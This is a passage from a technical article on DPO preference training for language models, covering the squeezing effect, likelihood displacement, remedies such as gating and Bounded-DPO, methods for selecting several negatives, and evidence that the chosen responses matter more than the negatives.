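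For a small step, we can work out which responses gain. The log-probability of any response other than $y$ changes by about

$$\Delta\log p_i\approx\eta\,(p_i-c),\qquad c=\sum_j p_j^2-p_y$$

A response gains probability only if its current probability is above the threshold $c$. In the example, $c$ is 0.44 when the fourth response is the negative and 0.16 when the second is. The threshold is high when the negative is unlikely. It is also high when one response dominates the distribution, because the sum of squares is then large. If all the responses are equally likely, the threshold is zero and every response except the negative gains.

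Step size also matters. With very small steps, the penalized response would supply 29% of the leader's gain in the first row and 97% in the second. Ren and Sutherland likewise find that a higher learning rate strengthens the effect. They prove that the penalized option always loses probability and that the most likely of the others always gains it. They describe their other findings as general trends and illustrate them with a 50-option classifier. When they penalized the leading option, most of its probability went to other likely options. When they penalized an option with a probability of about 0.00001, the leader gained and even the other likely options lost heavily.

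The policy gradient from the first section avoids most of this because, unlike DPO, it multiplies each push by the response's sampling probability. With a step of 0.02 instead of 1, penalizing the fourth response would raise the leader by only 0.002.

### What the example leaves out

The calculation includes only the push on the negative, but DPO also pushes the chosen response up. If both pushes act on the same four logits with equal strength, the terms in $p_i$ cancel. The chosen response's logit rises by $\eta$, the negative's falls by $\eta$, and the other two don't change. If the third response is the chosen one and the fourth is the negative, the probabilities become 0.533, 0.267, 0.193 and 0.007. The most likely response now loses probability, so there is no squeezing towards it.

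In a language model, this cancellation is exact only where the two responses have the same preceding text, up to and including the first token where they differ. After that, the model predicts each token of the negative in a context that the chosen response doesn't share, so the upward push no longer cancels the squeezing there.

The example also treats the logits as independent, but a language model computes all its logits from the same parameters, so pushing down a token in one context changes predictions in other contexts, especially similar ones. This is how squeezing within the negative can spread to unrelated responses, and why softmax arithmetic alone can't predict the size of the effect. Ren and Sutherland leave the interaction between the two pushes to future work.

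### Where the probability went in language models

To see whether real models behave this way, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. The pairs came from either UltraFeedback or Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen response, the negative, and many texts outside the training pairs. These included paraphrases of both responses, answers to other questions, random English sentences and shuffled words.

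During DPO, the likelihood of the negative response fell fastest, and its paraphrases fell faster than those of the chosen response, so the model was learning to separate the chosen response from the negative. But the chosen response and the other tracked texts also ended up less likely than they were before training.

The missing probability seems to have gone to the token the model already ranked first at each position, even though that token was often not the one in the chosen response. Summed over the positions in a chosen response, the log-probability of the top-ranked token rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. Ordinary supervised training had raised the log-probability of the chosen response itself from −130 to −90. Where the chosen response did use the top-ranked token, its probability presumably rose too, so the response's overall fall must have come from the other positions.

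Ren and Sutherland suggest that this growing certainty explains why DPO models sometimes repeat phrases. They also found that the probabilities fell faster after ten epochs of supervised training than after one. This fits the theory, because longer supervised training concentrates the model's predictions and makes the negative less likely. But the extra training could also have changed the model in other ways that affect DPO.

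### On-policy pairs and training on both responses first

The same account may partly explain why on-policy pairs often work better. A negative that the model in training sampled itself probably has more probability to lose, as in the second and third rows of the table, than one written by a person or another model, which may have very little. Ren and Sutherland simulated on-policy DPO only with the 50-option classifier. They did not track it in a language model because the training responses keep changing. They expect that on-policy training also helps for other reasons.

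Their remedy keeps the existing pairs but makes the negatives more likely before DPO by adding them to supervised training, which normally uses only the chosen responses. They tested this on Qwen1.5-1.8B, with two epochs of supervised training followed by DPO. The table shows how often judges preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a model trained in the usual way.

| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
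|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.29% | 46.79% |
| 2 | 65.18% | 51.51% |
| 4 | 69.28% | 60.45% |
| 6 | 66.67% | 54.32% |

The extra training made the model slightly worse before DPO but better after it. The size of the benefit depends on the judge, and with Claude as the judge there was almost no benefit after two epochs. The comparison left out degenerate answers, which were less common with the new method, so it may understate the gain. But the new method also doubled the number of supervised examples. Training a control model on the same number of extra good responses would show whether using the negatives as the extra examples matters.

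Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, later tested the remedy of raising the negatives' probability before DPO, using Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH, and found less favourable results. The remedy did not protect the chosen responses, which lost 12.2 in log-probability during DPO, compared with 11.9 without it. It did reduce the damage to unrelated responses, which lost 20.3 instead of 27.6.

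### Likelihood displacement and very similar pairs

Likelihood displacement is a fall in the chosen response's probability during preference training. The term comes from Razin and colleagues' *Unintentional Unalignment* (2025). The DPO loss can improve despite this fall because it depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and negative responses. Suppose the chosen response starts at 0.4 and the negative at 0.1. If they fall to 0.2 and 0.01, the ratio rises from 4 to 20 and the loss improves, while 0.29 of the model's probability moves to responses outside the pair. Cho, Oh and colleagues point out in *Rethinking DPO* (2025) that driving the negative's probability to zero minimizes the loss even if the chosen response's probability is low, as long as it isn't zero.

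Squeezing is one cause of displacement. Another is close similarity between the two responses, which can lower the chosen response even if the negative is likely. DPO moves the parameters along $g(y_w)-g(y_l)$, where $g(y)$ is again the direction that makes $y$ more probable. For a small step, the chosen response's log-probability therefore changes in proportion to

$$g(y_w)\cdot\big(g(y_w)-g(y_l)\big)=\lVert g(y_w)\rVert^2-g(y_w)\cdot g(y_l)$$

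If the chosen and negative responses are unrelated, the second term is near zero and the chosen response becomes more likely. If they are very similar, the two terms nearly cancel. The chosen response becomes less likely if the second term is larger than the first, which can happen when the negative response has the larger gradient.

Two solutions to a sum might differ in one digit and then continue with the same words. If the model gives the next word a probability of 0.95 after the correct digit and 0.80 after the wrong one, the chosen response pushes that word's logit up by $1-0.95=0.05$ and the negative pushes it down by $1-0.80=0.20$. If the model's internal states in the two contexts are nearly the same, the larger downward push lowers the logit in both, so the correct solution loses probability on words that both solutions share. This may be why Chen and colleagues' near-copies with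 two swapped tokens ruined the model.

A related problem arises in reinforcement learning. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) extends his analysis to group relative policy optimization, which compares several responses to the same prompt. He identifies tokens within a negative response that training should not penalize, and reports average gains on maths benchmarks from a method based on this idea.

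In safety training, the chosen and negative responses can be very similar because a model often refuses an unsafe request in much the same way each time. If both are refusals, pushing down the negative can also lower the probability of the chosen response and make compliance more likely. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Gemma-2B-IT on its own responses to unsafe requests. DPO lowered the refusal rate from 80.5% to 77.0% on training prompts and from 72.3% to 70.8% on test prompts. They then removed half of the pairs using a filter by Razin and colleagues, which scores how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses are. The refusal rates rose to 84.6% on training prompts and 78.5% on test prompts.

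Since the model had written both responses, this experiment suggests that on-policy data alone doesn't prevent harm from similar pairs. But the evidence is thin, because the test figures are consistent with a set of only 65 prompts. With a set that size, DPO would have lost one refusal, and the filter would have gained five over DPO. Luo and colleagues also use "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" interchangeably, which hides the difference between the two causes. Making the negative more likely should reduce squeezing, but it wouldn't solve the problem of two likely responses that are nearly identical.

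### Bounding or gating the push on the negative

Several methods keep the pairs as they are and weaken the push on the negative. The one that Cho and colleagues propose, Bounded-DPO, replaces the negative's current probability in the loss with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$$

The mixture can't fall below $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$, so pushing the negative's probability towards zero can lower the loss only by a limited amount. With $\lambda=0.5$, this can at most double the ratio in the loss. Any further improvement has to come from the chosen response.

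This gives a guarantee for a dataset with one pair. If the loss never rises during training, the ratio $\pi_\theta(y_w)/\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l)$ never falls below its starting value, so the chosen response's probability stays at or above $1-\lambda$ times its original value. At $\lambda=0.5$, it can fall by no more than half. By comparison, a fall of 11.9 in log-probability, as in Pythia-410M, divides a response's probability by almost 150,000. The guarantee doesn't cover real training, which uses many pairs that share parameters.

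Bounded-DPO pushes a negative down less as its probability falls below its value at the start of training. The push on the negative's log-probability includes the factor $\lambda\pi_\theta(y_l)/\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l)$. This factor equals $\lambda$ at the start for every negative, so negatives that were already unlikely get no extra protection at first. At $\lambda=0.5$, it drops to about 0.01 once a negative has a hundredth of its original probability. Cho and colleagues compared the losses on a toy task with four responses per prompt, two of them outside the training data. They conclude that DPO can shift probability to responses outside the data, and report that Bounded-DPO outperformed existing methods on real models.

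They also examine the simpler remedy of adding ordinary supervised training on the chosen response. With common settings, the added term pushes the chosen response up at least ten times as hard as DPO does. This prevents displacement but can reduce preference training to little more than imitating the chosen responses.

The gate that Mouiche and Bahi introduce depends on the negative's current probability instead. Let $s$ be the geometric mean of the probabilities of its tokens. The gate is

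$$g=\sigma\big(50\,(s-0.10)\big)$$

and it multiplies the negative's log-ratio in the DPO loss. At an average token probability of 0.20 the gate is 0.99, so training is almost unchanged. It is 0.5 at 0.10 and 0.08 at 0.05. Zhang, Cai and colleagues had used a similar weight, based on log-probability, in their captioning experiments. Mouiche and Bahi also tried a second gate based on the tenth percentile of the token probabilities, which catches a few very unlikely tokens in an otherwise likely text.

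The table shows how average log-probabilities changed during preference training of Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH. IPO and Cal-DPO are earlier variants of DPO that limit how far the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses move apart.

| Method | Chosen | Negative | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| DPO after supervised training on both responses | −12.20 | −23.26 | −20.27 |
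| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
| DPO with the gate | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |

The gate reversed the fall in the chosen response's probability, but the results don't show that singling out unlikely negatives was necessary. Cal-DPO did nearly as well without taking into account how likely the negative was. The second gate never reduces its factor below 0.44, yet it raised the chosen response slightly more, by 1.30.

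The gate also has a side effect that may account for much of the improvement. Suppose $\beta=0.1$, the chosen response's log-ratio is 0 and the negative's is −30. Plain DPO gives this pair a weight of only 0.05 because the two responses are already well separated. A gate of 0.02 removes nearly all of that separation from the loss, which raises the weight to 0.49. The push on the negative falls to about a fifth of its former strength, while the push on the chosen response becomes ten times as strong. Mouiche and Bahi describe this as a second benefit of the method, but it makes the cause of the gains harder to identify, because the chosen response's probability could be rising simply from the stronger push on it. Applying the same gate to the negative's gradient while keeping the original DPO weight would separate the two effects.

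The severity of the problem also depends on the model. On Anthropic-HH, plain DPO lowered the chosen responses by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B. In LLaMA-7B, it lowered them by only 0.06 on the same dataset and raised them by 1.13 on UltraFeedback. With the gate, the chosen responses rose in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. Evidence that the answers improved is weaker. In 32 comparisons judged by GPT-4 or GPT-5.4, the gated models won between 52.0% and 68.7% of the time, but all the comparisons used the same 30 prompts.

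### Sharpness-aware minimization

Luo and colleagues compute each update with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which takes a small trial step in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. When the loss penalizes an unlikely response, the trial step makes that response more likely and the leader less likely, so the resulting update raises the leader's logit less than an ordinary gradient update would.

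In the example with four responses, a trial step of 0.5 on the logits lowers the leading response's probability from 0.60 to 0.547 and raises the fourth's from 0.02 to 0.040. An update that uses the gradient computed after this trial step raises the leading response to 0.671 instead of 0.687 and leaves the second response at 0.267 instead of 0.254. The improvement is modest even though the trial step is exaggerated.

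Ordinary SAM nearly doubles the computation. Luo and colleagues apply the trial step only to the model's last layer, which adds 2 to 3% to the training time. In GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, this version raised the probability of the chosen responses, slowed the fall in the probability of the negatives, and stopped the model's most confident responses from becoming more likely. In Mistral-7B, it raised the win rate on Arena-Hard from 19.0% to 23.1% and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 13.1% to 13.9%. It also raised the test refusal rate in the safety experiment from 70.8% to 75.4%, and to 87.7% when combined with the filter for similar pairs.

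The gains depend on the size of the trial step, which they selected from three values. On Anthropic-HH with Pythia-2.8B, the best value raised the win rate against the supervised model from 70.5% to 72.3%, but the other two lowered it to 69.5% and 68.5%. All three raised the win rate against the dataset's chosen responses. The method may also help for reasons other than squeezing, since SAM often improves how well models generalize in ordinary supervised learning.

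### Selecting pairs with a large likelihood difference

If unlikely negatives were always harmful, it would seem risky to favour pairs in which one response is much less likely than the other. Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, did exactly that and report better models. They kept a pair only if

$$\left|\frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right|\ge\delta$$

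where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. At $\delta=1$, the typical token of one response must be at least 2.7 times as likely as that of the other.

They trained Mistral-7B and two 8-billion-parameter Llama models on UltraFeedback, then tested them on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. One Llama model's score rose from 7.40 with all the pairs to 7.80 with 31% of them. The other's rose from 7.74 to 7.88 with 57%. Mistral's rose from 6.96 to 7.13 with 70%, but gained almost nothing at stricter thresholds. The gains were largest on coding, maths and reasoning.

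These results need not conflict with the squeezing effect, because the rule uses the absolute difference and so selects two kinds of pair. In some pairs the negative is the unlikely response, and squeezing is a concern. In others the model gives the negative a higher probability than the chosen response, so the negative is a mistake the model is likely to make, the kind that on-policy training aims to correct. Diwan and colleagues do not report how many pairs were of each kind. The second kind could be common, since Yuan and colleagues' reference model gave the negative a higher probability in about 45% of all UltraFeedback pairs, before any correction for length.

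The difference is also a poor measure of how unlikely either response is. Average token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 differ by more than $\delta=1$ in log probability, yet the gate described above would leave a negative at 0.3 almost untouched. The rule would discard a pair at 0.03 and 0.02, although both responses are very unlikely.

The score gap may also explain part of the improvement. Diwan and colleagues found that pairs with larger likelihood differences also had larger differences in GPT-4's ratings, so the rule partly selected for clearer labels. Their main comparison is with the full dataset, not a random subset of the same size. Training on fewer pairs means fewer updates, which could itself limit squeezing.

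A direct test would be to split the selected pairs by whether the chosen or the rejected response is more likely under the reference model, match the two groups for size, score gap and quality of the chosen responses, and train a model on each. If the squeezing effect matters for pair selection, the group with the more likely negatives should produce the better model. If the group with unlikely negatives did just as well, there would be little reason to consider squeezing when selecting pairs, even if it still changed the model's probabilities.

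## Selecting several negatives to cover the model's poor responses

Most of the rules so far choose one negative for each prompt, but a model can usually fail a prompt in several ways. Asked how to get coffee out of a wool jumper, it might refuse to answer, drift into the history of coffee, or recommend bleach, which ruins wool. Training on a pair with the refusal as its negative makes that refusal less likely, and probably similar refusals too, but it does little to make the bleach answer less likely. The bleach answer may even gain some of the probability that the refusal loses.

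Over thousands of prompts, randomly chosen negatives would include every common kind of failure, but a fixed rule might miss some. For example, if the reward model scores refusals lowest, pairing the best response with the worst selects a refusal as the negative whenever the pool contains one, and the other failures go uncorrected.

### Covering a pool with k negatives

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *AMPO*, choose several negatives per prompt so that every poor response lies close to at least one of them. For each prompt, their method takes five steps:

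1. Sample a pool of responses from the model, and score each from 0 to 1 with a reward model.
2. Convert each response to a vector with an embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. Take the highest-scoring response as the chosen one.
4. Select $k$ negatives from the rest.
5. Train on all $k+1$ responses at once, with a loss that raises the chosen response's share of their combined probability.

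They compare three rules for the fourth step. The most elaborate, Opt-Select, looks for the set $S$ of $k$ negatives that minimizes

$$\text{Cost}(S)=\sum_i w_i\,\min_{j\in S} d_{ij},\qquad w_i=e^{\bar r-r_i}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the vectors of responses $i$ and $j$, $r_i$ is a response's score and $\bar r$ is the average score. Each response adds its distance to the nearest selected negative, multiplied by a weight that is larger for low scores.

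The argument for this cost uses a Lipschitz assumption, which limits how fast a quantity can change with distance. Gupta and colleagues assume that if training pushes the probability of response $j$ to zero, the probability of any other response $i$ can be at most $L\,d_{ij}$ for some constant $L$. Lowering the probability of one response therefore also lowers the probability of nearby responses. They exempt the chosen response from this limit.

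Suppose the pool contains a chosen response and five others, which lie along a line. P, Q and R recommend bleach in different words, while S and T ramble.

| Response | Position | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.1 | 1.27 |
| Q | 1 | 0.3 | 1.04 |
| R | 2 | 0.2 | 1.15 |
| S | 8 | 0.6 | 0.77 |
| T | 10 | 0.5 | 0.85 |

Of the ten possible pairs of negatives, Q and T give the lowest total weighted distance. P and R are each 1 away from the nearest negative and S is 2 away, so the total is $1.27+1.15+2\times0.77=3.96$. Selecting P and R, the responses with the lowest scores, gives a total of 12.5 because the rambling answers, S and T, are far from both. If $L$ is 0.05, selecting Q and T limits P and R to a probability of 0.05 each and S to 0.10, whereas selecting P and R would allow S to reach 0.30 and T to reach 0.40.

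Larger pools have too many sets to check one by one. The practical version starts with a random set and repeatedly makes the single swap that lowers the cost most, until no swap lowers it further. Starting from P and R, it would first replace R with T and then P with Q. This kind of search ends with a cost at most five times the minimum.

### What the assumption supports

Adding up the limits for all the responses except the chosen one gives

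$$\sum_i w_i\,p_i\le L\cdot\text{Cost}(S)$$

so a low cost limits the total probability that poor responses can keep. In the example, the weighted total is at most 0.20 with Q and T as negatives and 0.62 with P and R. Gupta and colleagues claim something stronger, that the set with the lowest cost also allows the highest expected score. But their setup exempts the chosen response from the limit, so the model could give it a probability of 1 whichever negatives we select. Every set therefore allows the same highest expected score, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one over another.

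The assumption is also strong. DPO-style training lowers a negative's probability, but not to zero, and the limit is meaningful only if each response represents a family of similar texts, as in the first section's example. Exempting the chosen response rules out by assumption the problem from the previous section, where lowering the probability of a very similar negative also lowers that of the chosen response.

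The weights cause a more practical problem. Because scores run from 0 to 1, the worst response can count at most 2.7 times as much as the best, and distance usually matters more than score. In the example, the weights only decide between S and T. If those two were good answers, scoring 0.9 and 0.8, Opt-Select would still pick Q and T, and training would make T less likely. Multiplying the exponent by five would change the selection to P and R. Removing good responses before the search would also avoid this problem.

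### Clustering, bottom-k and the experiments

A simpler rule, AMPO-Coreset, uses $k$-means clustering to divide the pool into $k$ groups of nearby responses and takes the lowest-scoring response from each. In the example it would select P and T, at a cost of 4.9. It has the same problem with good answers, because it takes a negative from every cluster, even one that contains only good answers. The baseline, AMPO-BottomK, takes the $k$ lowest-scoring responses and uses similarity only to break ties.

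Gupta and colleagues tested the rules on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They sampled 32 responses per UltraFeedback prompt at a temperature of 0.8 and scored them with a Skywork reward model. The table shows win rates in percent, except for MT-Bench scores, which are out of 10.

| Selection | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.4 | 28.4 | 26.9 | 7.93 |
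| Best against worst, SimPO loss | 47.6 | 44.7 | 34.6 | 7.51 |
| BottomK | 50.8 | 50.5 | 35.3 | 8.11 |
| Coreset | 52.4 | 52.1 | 39.4 | 8.12 |
| Opt-Select | 51.6 | 51.2 | 37.9 | 7.96 |

The last three rows use the same chosen response, the best of 32, so they compare negatives fairly directly. Spreading the negatives out raised scores by about one point on AlpacaEval and three or four on Arena-Hard. Opt-Select, the rule with theoretical support, scored below plain clustering on every test. These differences are small for single results. With the 500 questions in Arena-Hard, a win rate near 39% has a standard error of about two points. The AlpacaEval gain from using several negatives instead of one was larger, but the loss also changed.

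Coreset's advantage over BottomK, if it is real, may not come from diversity. The lowest scores in each cluster are on average higher than the lowest scores in the whole pool, so Coreset also avoids some of the extreme responses that made poor negatives in the experiments with 200 samples. To separate the two explanations, one could replace each Coreset negative with a response of nearly the same score, drawn from as few clusters as possible. If these replacements worked equally well, the scores would explain the gain.

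One other result does fit the coverage argument. Gupta and colleagues varied the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 and found that performance generally fell as temperature rose, but less for Coreset and Opt-Select than for BottomK and SimPO. They presumably varied it when generating test answers, since all 32 responses in a pool sampled at temperature 0 would be identical. Higher temperatures make a model's less common failures appear more often, and a narrow set of negatives would miss those failures.

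### Where the model's likelihood enters

The weights depend only on scores. None of the three selection rules uses a response's probability, and neither does the code Gupta and colleagues published for Opt-Select. However, the algorithm lists probability as an input to selection, and they describe the method as balancing probability, score and diversity.

Likelihood still affects the selection indirectly, because the model generated the pool. Opt-Select minimizes a sum over samples, so if the model recommends bleach in ten of its 32 responses, those responses contribute ten terms, and the sum is much larger when no selected negative is near them. Divided by the pool size, the sum estimates an average over the responses that the model would write. Opt-Select therefore resembles the pairwise identity from the first section, where a negative counts for more if the model writes it often. Coreset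 loses most of this information because it takes one negative from each cluster, whether the cluster has one member or twenty.

Likelihood returns more directly in the loss. As printed, the loss pushes each negative down in proportion to

$$\pi_\theta(y_j)\,e^{\alpha(r_j-\bar r)}$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant and $\bar r$ is now the average score of the selected responses. As with SLiC's reward loss, the likeliest responses can dominate the update, so a single negative could take nearly all of the push, which would defeat the purpose of selecting a diverse set. The actual training may have avoided this. Gupta and colleagues report tuning two constants, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, that the printed loss does not contain. SimPO has constants with those names and averages log-probabilities over tokens, which would spread the push more evenly.

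### Self-Contrast

In an earlier paper, *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2024) used many negatives without scoring any of them. Each prompt came with one good answer, which was the target for supervised training. They sampled 32 or 64 responses per prompt from the trained model, embedded them, and discarded those most similar to the target, since these were the most likely to be good. They paired each remaining response they used with the target for DPO.

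Using one good answer with several bad ones assumes that good answers to a question resemble each other while bad ones differ. Formally, this means that gradients from chosen responses vary much less than gradients from negatives. By the theorem, one chosen response with enough negatives can then estimate the ideal update as accurately as several ordinary pairs, up to a limit. The limit exists because more negatives average away the variation among negatives, but not the variation from having a single chosen response.

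For example, suppose the gradients from chosen responses and negatives are independent, with variances of 1 and 9. An ordinary pair then has a variance of 10, and averaging five pairs reduces it to 2. One chosen response with nine negatives also gives $1+9/9=2$. However many negatives are added, the variance stays above 1, which is the variance from averaging ten ordinary pairs.

Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on prompts from three datasets. The HH-RLHF column shows how often a reward model preferred the trained model's response to the dataset's chosen response. The other two columns show MT-Bench scores. SPIN, an earlier method, uses one of the model's own responses as the negative, without filtering.

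| Training | UltraChat | Nectar | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 5.90 | 6.78 | 40.02% |
| DPO on labelled pairs | 6.64 | 7.22 | 80.74% |
| SPIN, one round | 6.55 | 7.06 | 78.53% |
| Self-Contrast, 1 negative | 6.75 | 7.28 | 82.26% |
| Self-Contrast, 8 negatives | 6.88 | 7.39 | 83.72% |
| Self-Contrast, 16 negatives | 6.87 | 7.41 | 85.45% |

More negatives helped, though on two of the datasets the gain stopped at about eight. Each update used the same number of prompts, so the gain did not come from taking more steps. Filtering mattered at least as much. Replacing SPIN's unfiltered negative with one filtered negative raised the MT-Bench score by about 0.2, while going from one filtered negative to eight raised it by just over 0.1. The average score on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed with the number of negatives.

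As Liu and colleagues made the filter stricter, keeping only responses further from the target, a larger share of the negatives were worse than the target, but past a certain point the trained model got worse. Very distant responses were often irrelevant to the question or too easy to tell apart from the target. Liu and colleagues kept the most distant 25% of responses for UltraChat and Nectar, and the most distant 75% for HH-RLHF.

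### When another negative adds information

The theorem treats the negatives as independent draws, but negatives for one prompt often share the same mistake. If the gradients of any two have a correlation of $c$, then $m$ negatives reduce the variance only as much as

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)c}$$

independent ones. At $c=0.1$, eight negatives are worth 4.7. At $c=0.5$ they are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than 2. Ten rewordings of the bleach advice therefore add little to the first, while a refusal adds something new. This is the best argument for diversity among negatives, whether it comes from a selection rule or from the decoder. A diverse set does have a cost, since it gives a rare failure as much space as a common one.

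A negative that differs from the others can still be useless if the model is already unlikely to produce it. In *DynamicPO*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for recommendation, where a language model picks the next item for a user and the negatives are other items. They trained Llama-2-7B on a music dataset with three losses and up to 19 negatives, and measured accuracy as the share of cases in which the model picked the right item out of 21.

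- With DMPO, which averages the implicit rewards of the negatives, accuracy rose from 62.2% with one negative to 63.3% with three, then fell to 59.4% with 19.
- With MPPO, it peaked at 69.2% with five negatives and fell to 66.5% with 19.
- With S-DPO, which has the same form as MC-PO's loss over several responses, it rose from 63.9% with one negative to 67.5% with 19.

Hu and colleagues blame the fall on easy negatives, and a small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the chosen item has an implicit reward of 0, fourteen negatives have −5, and one confusing negative has +1. The negatives average −4.6, so DMPO gives the whole group a weight of 0.01 and the confusing negative a fifteenth of that. S-DPO gives the confusing negative a weight of 0.71, because its softmax puts more weight on negatives with higher rewards. With a loss that averages, the model can thus learn almost nothing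 from the one item it gets wrong.

Their remedy keeps the negatives to which the model assigns a higher likelihood than to the chosen item or, if there are none, the most likely group. This kept 3.4 of 15 negatives on average. Combined with a separate adjustment of $\beta$ for each negative, it raised DMPO's accuracy with 19 negatives from 59.4% to 68.5%. Similarly, in MC-PO, three negatives drawn by implicit reward improved on a single negative, while three random ones barely did.

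Diversity and likelihood are separate reasons to add a negative, and a good set may need only a few. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) selects images with different meanings as negatives for a model that reads pictures and text. Performance peaked at three images, and adding more brought no benefit. Three images chosen for their similarity to the correct one did worse than three chosen by the full method.

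## Experiments in which the chosen response matters more than the negative

The selection rules so far all try to find better negatives. That effort may be misplaced if a model learns mainly from the chosen responses, as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* concludes. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been fine-tuned only to imitate good answers. They took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a set of conversations. They collected responses to each prompt from several sources, scored them with a Skywork reward model, and kept five per prompt, labelled best, high, medium, low and worst.

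### Changing one side of the pair

One series of runs always used the best of the five responses as the chosen response and varied the negative. The other always used the worst as the negative and varied the chosen response. The last two columns show length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs. The model scored 12.7% before DPO.

| Chosen | Negative | Average scores (UltraFeedback) | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
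|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | High | −0.9 and −3.2 | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| Best | Medium | −0.9 and −4.2 | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best | Low | −0.9 and −4.9 | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best | Worst | −0.9 and −8.5 | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| High | Worst | −3.2 and −8.5 | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Medium | Worst | −4.2 and −8.5 | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| Low | Worst | −4.9 and −8.5 | 25.8 | 15.2 |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response raised the win rate by 10.7 points, while changing the negative moved it by 2.9. The negative's average score covered a wider range, so the relative difference is even larger per unit of score. The win rate changed by 2.7 points per unit for the chosen response and about 0.5 for the negative.

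Improving the chosen response also widened the score gap, so part of the 10.7-point gain may come from the wider gap. Two rows with similar gaps allow a fairer comparison. Best against low has a gap of 4.0 and reached 34.5%, while low against worst has a gap of 3.6 and reached 25.8%. The difference between these rows is 8.7 points, so most of the gain remains when the gap hardly changes.

The researchers conclude that the negative's quality alone does not reliably predict performance. The Open Assistant 2 results, which show no steady trend, fit this conclusion better than the UltraFeedback results do. On UltraFeedback, when the best response was the chosen one, the worst negatives gave the highest score on four of the five tests. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, training with the worst negatives gave a score of 62.2, compared with 58.6 to 59.4 for the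 other negatives.

### Holding the chosen response fixed

A further experiment on UltraFeedback used six datasets with different combinations of quality and gap.

| Average score of chosen | Average score of negative | Gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | −6.53 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | −4.90 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | −8.08 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | −4.90 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | −8.61 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
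| −6.59 | −8.08 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

The first two datasets share the same chosen responses, and so do the next two. Widening the score gap raised the win rate by 1.4 points in one pair and 0.8 in the other. Raising the quality of the chosen responses while the gap stayed nearly constant added 8.7 points at a gap of about 3.5 and 7.1 points at a gap of about 1.4.

The researchers also attribute gains of 4.6 and 3.0 points to a wider score gap, but the chosen responses in those comparisons were not equally good. The 4.6-point gain is the difference between a dataset at 33.0% and one at 28.4%. A third dataset, at 31.6%, has the same negatives as the one at 28.4% but better chosen responses. Better chosen responses therefore account for 3.2 of the 4.6 points, and worse negatives for the other 1.4. This is the study's best evidence that the chosen response matters more than the negative.

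### Training without negatives

The researchers also trained the model to imitate the best responses, without any negatives, and this achieved most of the gain on AlpacaEval. After training on UltraFeedback, imitation scored 35.8%, compared with 36.5% for DPO with the worst response as the negative. After training on Open Assistant 2, the scores were 18.7% and 20.9%. DPO had a clearer lead on other tests after training on UltraFeedback, scoring 62.2 against 57.1 on TruthfulQA and 77.4 against 74.1 on IFEval.

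The study's theory predicts that one kind of negative adds little to imitation. Suppose the chosen responses are fixed and each negative is a fresh, random sample from the current model. While the DPO weight stays near one half, the average update is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb E\big[g(y_w)\big]-\mathbb E\big[g(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

where $g(y)$ is again the direction that makes $y$ more probable. The second average is zero for the model's own samples, as in the first section. What remains is supervised training on the chosen responses. A more exact calculation adds a small KL penalty, and the approximation requires a small $\beta$. In the experiment, DPO with such negatives reached 37.6% on UltraFeedback and 19.0% on Open Assistant 2, close to the results of imitation.

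These negatives are as on-policy as possible, and most are probably worse than the chosen response. Their effects still cancel out on average, because random sampling pushes down the model's better and worse responses alike. If we instead draw several samples and use one with a low score, the average effect is no longer zero, and the update moves the model away from its own poor responses. The theorem shows that being likely under the model is not enough to make a negative useful, but it doesn't cover negatives selected for being both likely and bad.

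### Good responses that the data leaves out

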